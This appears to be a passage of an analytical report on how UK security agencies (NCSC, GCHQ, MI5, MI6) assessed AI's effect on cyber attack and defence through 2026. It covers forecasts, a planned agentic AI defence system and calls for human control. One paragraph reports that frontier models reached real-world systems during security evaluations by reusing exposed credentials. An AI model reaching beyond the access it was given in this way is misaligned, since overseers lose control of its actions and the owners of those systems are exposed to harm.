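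The NCSC's 2024 view of AI is out of date. It held that AI would matter most in social engineering and that finding flaws would remain largely a job for human experts. The NCSC had changed its view by May 2025, and the change since then has been large. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quoted Horne as saying that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

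According to CyberScoop, two independent studies in 2026 found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had outpaced every trend line that researchers were tracking. In June the Five Eyes agencies said of AI's effect on cyber attack and defence, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The 2024 forecast covered only the period to January 2026, so later developments don't prove it wrong, but it is no longer a useful guide to what AI can do.

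More flaws are being found, but Martin reported in November that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them. Most of the finders may be defenders, or attackers may need more time. Horne's warning is based on the assumption that such a rise is coming, which can be checked within months.

The digital divide that the NCSC forecast for 2027 is already visible. According to the 2026 review, even hackers with links to states often got in through flaws because victims had been slow to install available fixes. Meanwhile, the government was running frontier AI on its own networks to look for weaknesses.

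It is too early to judge the NCSC's forecast on fully automated attacks, because the period it covers has not ended. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for most of the work in a spying campaign, while people made a few key decisions. That is close to what the NCSC called unlikely, but it fits the forecast because people were still involved. Whether similar cases fit will depend on how much human involvement "fully automated" allows, and the NCSC did not define the term.

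It is also too early to know whether either forecast for 2028 is correct. EconoTimes noted that they describe possible attacks rather than ones that have happened. Even in 2028 this may be unclear, because investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI, and victims often keep the details private.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. Cryptography protects banking, messages and much else online. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed this to journalists, saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid."

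Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the threat from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. He said the threat was separate from research Anthropic had published that Monday on a theoretical quantum attack against next-generation cryptography.

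Whitehouse said there was "no immediate threat". He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. The Prime Minister's office agreed with the NSA that the risk was potentially serious but not imminent or widespread, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 forecasts did not predict this. They dealt with flaws in how people write and set up software, which a supplier can usually fix with an update. A weakness in the mathematics of an algorithm affects every product that uses it, and fixing it may mean replacing the algorithm everywhere. Only the general warning in 2025 that surprise was likely covers such a discovery.

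It has not changed the NCSC's timetable so far. The centre still wants organisations to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that post-quantum cryptography already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that the deadlines "aren't optional". The American agency went further and urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up at once. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), a blog post from the same week, acknowledged that cryptography was developing "more quickly than we are used to", which seems a little inconsistent with keeping a deadline four years away.

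### The case that AI helps defenders

The NCSC has said in all its assessments that AI also helps defenders. In 2024 it expected AI to offset some of the threat by detecting attacks and malicious emails and by helping developers design safer software, but said it needed more work to judge how much. By November 2026 it was more confident, and said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders".

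It argues that defenders have an advantage because they own or run the systems under attack, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. An attacker has to work from outside with less information. If both sides have equally good AI, the defender can use it on the whole system and fix the weaknesses it finds.

The best evidence for this so far is Project DROMOS, a trial in which the government used AI to find weaknesses in its own networks. Officials planned it as a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities". In addition to GCHQ's planned AI cyber defence system, the government has set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

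But finding a flaw does not fix it. Horne blamed decades of "tech on the cheap", in which organisations kept old systems and put off upgrades to save money. Some of those systems no longer get updates from their makers, so a list of their flaws helps an attacker more than it helps an owner who can't afford a replacement. Whitehouse wrote in 2025 that people already knew how to build secure products but had too little commercial reason to do so. The government now plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products.

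Alan Woodward, a professor of cyber security at Surrey University, agreed that advanced AI could help defenders find and fix flaws, but warned that if they can't get access to it, "the bad guys will beat them to it". The NCSC said the defenders' advantage was "not a given" and would take investment and discipline. A bank with a large security team can probably manage both, but a small water company or a local hospital may not be able to.

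## The Bletchley Park lecture of May 2026

On 27 May 2026 Keast-Butler gave the first GCHQ Annual Lecture at Bletchley Park. AI had taken up only a few paragraphs of her Birmingham speech two years earlier, but here she discussed it throughout the first half, which was about technology. She then turned to Russia and Britain's allies. The full text appears in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026).

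Keast-Butler acknowledged that heads of intelligence agencies rarely speak in public, and said she was doing so because "we are at a moment of consequence". She said she had never seen a higher "risk of miscalculation" in three decades of national security work, presumably meaning the risk that one state misjudges another and sets off a conflict. She also wanted businesses to act, and a secret agency can hardly persuade them without speaking openly. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats* noted that Richard Horne had given a similar message a month earlier. According to Security Matters, GCHQ plans to make this an annual lecture in which the director sets out the agency's view of the threats.

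Keast-Butler used Alastair Denniston, GCHQ's first director, as her example of early preparation. In January 1939, months before the war, he asked Newnham College, Cambridge, to pick out its best talent for codebreaking. She wanted Britain to prepare just as early for the next Russian attack or "a massive leap in frontier tech".

### The narrowing window

Keast-Butler's main claim was that in technology and data there is "a narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead". This implies that Britain and its allies were still ahead, but she did not say by how much or when the window might close.

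Keast-Butler began with war, which she said was coming to rely more on data, AI and automation, and she gave Ukraine and Iran as examples. Technology companies, she added, were releasing AI products at a remarkable pace. She also said that "algorithms are weaponised", often in ways just short of open warfare, but did not say which algorithms or who was using them.

She also said that China was "now a tech superpower" with sophisticated cyber, intelligence and military capabilities. She offered no evidence, but The Record's *Russia conducting daily attacks on UK 'from seabed to cyberspace'* reported some. Dutch military intelligence had warned a month earlier that China had matched the United States in offensive cyber capabilities. The Record's parent company had also seen documents about a Chinese system to develop AI for attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. Both support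 her claim about China's cyber capabilities, but neither shows how close China is to the West in AI generally.

Keast-Butler also argued that AI makes data more valuable because it can extract more from the same records, and faster. She said China understood this. The point matters for security because a large haul of stolen records is of limited use while people have to read it. Once software can read it, an old theft can become more damaging than it was at the time.

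Her best-supported claim was that frontier AI was "rapidly unearthing fault lines" in technology that society relies on every day. CyberScoop's *UK spy chief labels AI ‘unstoppable force’ with offensive, defensive ramifications* linked this to a recent report by the AI Security Institute, which found that advanced models had passed earlier benchmarks for finding vulnerabilities on their own. The surge in software fixes later that year also supports her claim.

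She concluded that companies should make cyber security "ten times more urgent" and that people at home should replace passwords with passkeys. A passkey is a cryptographic key that stays on the user's phone or computer, so the user has no password to reveal in response to a fraudulent email. Passkeys are therefore a sensible defence against convincing phishing messages written by AI, though they don't fix flaws in software.

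### "An unstoppable force"

Keast-Butler said that AI is "an unstoppable force with great opportunity", the line that made the headlines, and immediately added that it carried risks too. She had just described how GCHQ uses AI in its own operations.

In context, the passage about AI as an unstoppable force is closer to a case for adopting AI, with a caution attached. CyberScoop and AP's *UK cyberspying chief calls AI 'an unstoppable force' and warns about Russia* (2026) both opened by linking it to her remark about weaponised algorithms, which came much earlier in the lecture, and this made it sound like an alarm about weapons. AP also reported her as saying that the West risked losing the conflict in cyberspace. That sentence does not appear in ThePrint's text, where the closest phrase is the "narrowing window".

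As AI becomes more autonomous, she said, "we all have an intergenerational duty to harness and secure it for good". "Secure" here presumably means to protect AI from attack and misuse, and "intergenerational" suggests that she expects today's choices to have lasting effects. But it is hard to hold anyone to a duty that everyone shares. She recalled the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley, but she did not ask developers to have models tested before release, propose limits on how much AI systems may do by themselves, or discuss what should happen if people lost control of one. The closest she came to a request of developers was asking society to build security into new technologies.

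She did not explain why she considers AI unstoppable. If she meant that Britain can't stop it alone, she is right, since most of the leading developers and their data centres are abroad. But a group of governments might be able to, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers, and governments could control that supply if they agreed to. The best argument on her side is that they probably won't agree. The United States and China would each have to trust that the other was not carrying on in secret, and her own account of China gives little reason to expect that trust.

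Calls for a halt had failed before. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, who would soon join Keast-Butler on the Taskforce's advisory board, signed it. The laboratories carried on, which shows that competing companies will not stop just because someone asks them to. No major government tried to require a pause, so the letter's failure doesn't show what would happen if governments did.

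A government can also limit AI without stopping it, by delaying a release, requiring tests or forbidding a particular use. Keast-Butler didn't argue against such measures in the lecture. Still, an official who thinks AI can't be stopped will tend to put her effort into adapting to it, as she did. Six months later, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, emphasised limits instead. He warned that AI development was in danger of outrunning human control and that the world urgently needed guardrails, according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

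### The planned AI cyber defence system

The main news in the lecture was that GCHQ had spent the past few months on "the blueprint for a new national cyber defence capability", which would "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine speed cyber defence". Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

A defence that waits for an analyst to read an alert may respond too late if attackers use AI to exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. An automated system would monitor a network for suspicious activity, determine whether it was an attack, and block the traffic or isolate the affected machines. The Record reported that the NCSC would deliver the system, and that it should detect and respond to attacks faster than human operators can.

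Keast-Butler did not say what the new system would cost, whose AI models it would use, whether private companies would have to join, or what it could do on their networks without asking them. The Stack remarked on the lack of detail and had received no answer from GCHQ when it published. It pointed to what the NCSC already does, such as scanning millions of ports (the numbered channels through which computers accept connections) and running honeypots (decoy systems to attract attackers). The new system may build on this work, but GCHQ did not say so.

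AP called the plan a "national cybershield" for infrastructure and businesses, and reported that it was "thought to be several years from completion". SecurityWeek's *UK Cyberspying Chief Calls AI ‘an Unstoppable Force’ and Warns About Russia*, another version of the same AP story, omits the estimate. The estimate is plausible for a project that existed only as a blueprint, but it rests on one unattributed phrase. If the estimate is right, the system could easily arrive after the attacks it is meant to stop. A month after the lecture, the Five Eyes agencies said that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months, and the NCSC expects AI-enabled attacks on old technology in critical infrastructure by 2028.

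In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in a blog post that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that Chismon began from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems". An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a defender whose agent crashes a hospital's computers has caused the disruption it was meant to prevent. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which systems the defender's agent may act on and who is responsible for its mistakes.

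The worry became more concrete that summer, after models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. An agent that defends a national network would need wide access to it, and the agent's builders would have to be confident that it would stay within its limits.

Chismon's view is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's statement in November that the structural advantage would remain with defenders, though both can be true if defenders are slower to let AI act freely on the systems they control. Keast-Butler's plan depends on defenders catching up. By early December 2026, no budget, launch date or list of protected networks was public.

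### AI inside GCHQ and its partnerships with AI companies

Keast-Butler was a little more specific than in 2024 about how GCHQ uses AI. She said the agency was "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations" to "enhance algorithms, translate foreign languages, and find needles in haystacks". GCHQ has used machine learning for decades, but its use of frontier models is newer.

One of her examples was translation. GCHQ collects communications in many languages and has a limited number of linguists, so a model that produces rough translations lets them spend their time on the messages that matter. Another example, finding needles in haystacks, means picking out a few important items from a mass of data. Mistakes are harder to spot there than in a translation, which a linguist can check against the original. She also mentioned enhancing algorithms but did not say what that involved. She repeated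 her 2024 assurance that GCHQ uses AI responsibly and ethically, but gave no figures for how much time it saves or how often it is wrong.

She also mentioned "our new partnerships with frontier AI labs", alongside research in Manchester and start-ups supported by HMGCC, a government engineering centre for national security. She wanted to bring the newest technology into the intelligence agencies and use GCHQ's security knowledge to improve products for everyone. She did not name any of the labs or describe any contracts.

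The partnerships can benefit both sides, because GCHQ needs to know early what a new model can do to the networks it defends, and the developers, who are obvious targets for foreign spies, need advice on protecting their models. But GCHQ also gathers intelligence, and the public can't tell from the lecture whether the partnerships also support that work. GCHQ could also find it awkward to criticise a company whose models it relies on, which is one reason to keep model testing at the AI Security Institute.

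### Her view of technology sovereignty

The partnerships bear on how far a country can depend on foreign technology and remain secure, a question she had taken up earlier in the lecture. She defined technology sovereignty as "the agency, ability and agility of nations to shape their own digital future". Some countries try to stay safe by keeping data within their borders and shutting out foreign IT. "But that doesn't work," she said. Sovereignty did not have to mean "made in the UK" as long as Britain carefully managed its supply chains, dependencies and data.

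Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *The U.K.’s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China* that Keast-Butler did not call for a ban on foreign equipment. Keast-Butler had, however, complained of "pervasive Chinese technology" moments before.

She treated encryption as a special case. She said it keeps British fighter jets flying and secures the nuclear deterrent, and that GCHQ mathematicians were working on new forms of it. In the 1970s they had pioneered public key cryptography, which now protects online shopping. She seems to think Britain should itself make the few things its secrets depend on, and choose carefully whom to trust for the rest.

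The objection is that managing a dependency doesn't remove it. A British agency can inspect a supplier, spread its orders among several and keep copies of its data, but it can't make a foreign company keep selling, or stop that company's government from forbidding it. The leading frontier developers are American. AP observed that Donald Trump's "America First" policy was straining relations between London and Washington while Keast-Butler celebrated eighty years of intelligence sharing with the Americans. She added that ties with European partners "continue to deepen", which The Stack thought was a pointed remark.

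Her colleagues in government took this objection seriously. In late April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had set out plans to develop British AI and rely less on overseas technology, according to NCC Group's *UK Minister speech on AI sovereignty* (2026). Kendall said Britain could either shape its AI future or be "left at its mercy and whim". According to RUSI, she too wanted to keep close ties with the United States while working more with other "middle power" nations.

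Kendall and Keast-Butler both favoured British technology and foreign partners, so their positions are compatible. But Kendall wanted less dependence, while Keast-Butler was content to manage it. Her position is more realistic for the next few years, because Britain can't quickly replace American frontier models and would be less safe without them. It is weakest on the cyber defence system, where the choice of model matters a good deal. If the system ran on a foreign company's model, losing access during a crisis could disable it.

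### Reactions

Most news reports led with Russia or with the "unstoppable force" and did not test Keast-Butler's claims about AI. In the lecture, she accused Moscow of daily attacks "from the seabed to cyberspace" and cited new intelligence that almost half a million Russian soldiers had been killed since the war in Ukraine began.

The Stack reported her appeal to businesses to take cyber security more seriously, and noted that GCHQ had been advertising in February for its own chief information security officer on a salary of £90,000.

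The Washington Examiner's complaint that Keast-Butler had been soft on Beijing has some basis. She listed specific Russian acts, including sabotage, assassination attempts and the smuggling of Western technology, but spoke only generally about China's capabilities and its "widespread cyber operations". Yet her argument about the narrowing window is largely about China, which she presented as a more lasting rival in technology than Russia.

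### How the heads of MI5 and MI6 spoke about AI

Sir Ken McCallum of MI5 gave his annual threat update on 13 October 2026, less than five months after the lecture. He agreed with Keast-Butler about cyber security, saying that AI was "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders, but he also described dangers she had not mentioned. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) lists propaganda tailored to individuals, drones equipped with AI, and biological weapons, which worried him most and which he said might include new pathogens.

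McCallum also worried that people with little skill might become more capable if governments did not put effective "guardrails" around the technology, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). The NCSC had made a similar judgement about novice hackers in 2024, but a novice with a better phishing email does far less harm than one with a pathogen. McCallum described himself as "not easy to alarm", Khanna reported, and he treated AI systems as a possible danger in themselves as well as a tool for others.

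In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), Farah Pandith and Ezra Hess praised his appeal to the whole of society but wrote that he had only touched on the threat from algorithm-driven echo chambers. Keast-Butler had said even less about it.

Blaise Metreweli of MI6 gave the starkest warning of the three, at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026. She said the peril of AI was "real" and the world should prepare for a period of "broad, complex cyber disruption". ABC News reported that MI6 was tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks", in which rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack critical infrastructure and the cryptography that the global economy relies on.

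She also spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build more capable AI, which then does the same. She said the world needed mechanisms to keep AI from growing "beyond our ability to oversee or control" it. Keast-Butler had noted that AI was becoming more autonomous but had not raised this possibility.

Metreweli also urged developers to open their laboratories and technologies to testing and to keep humans involved in all key decisions. She wanted them to act before anyone compelled them, since regulation would lag behind the technology. She said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global agreement, because "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere".

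Some of the difference comes from their jobs. Keast-Butler's agency defends networks, McCallum's counters terrorism, and Metreweli addressed a foreign audience in support of a diplomatic effort. Timing probably matters too. Metreweli spoke more than six months after Keast-Butler and in the same week as Burnham's warning about human control, so her speech may reflect a change in government policy as much as a difference between the two women.

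Metreweli wants humans involved in all key decisions, while Keast-Butler wants a defence that works at machine speed. This disagreement could have practical consequences. Blocking one suspicious connection does not need human approval, but taking a hospital's network offline to stop an attack from spreading is clearly a key decision, and it may have to be made in seconds.
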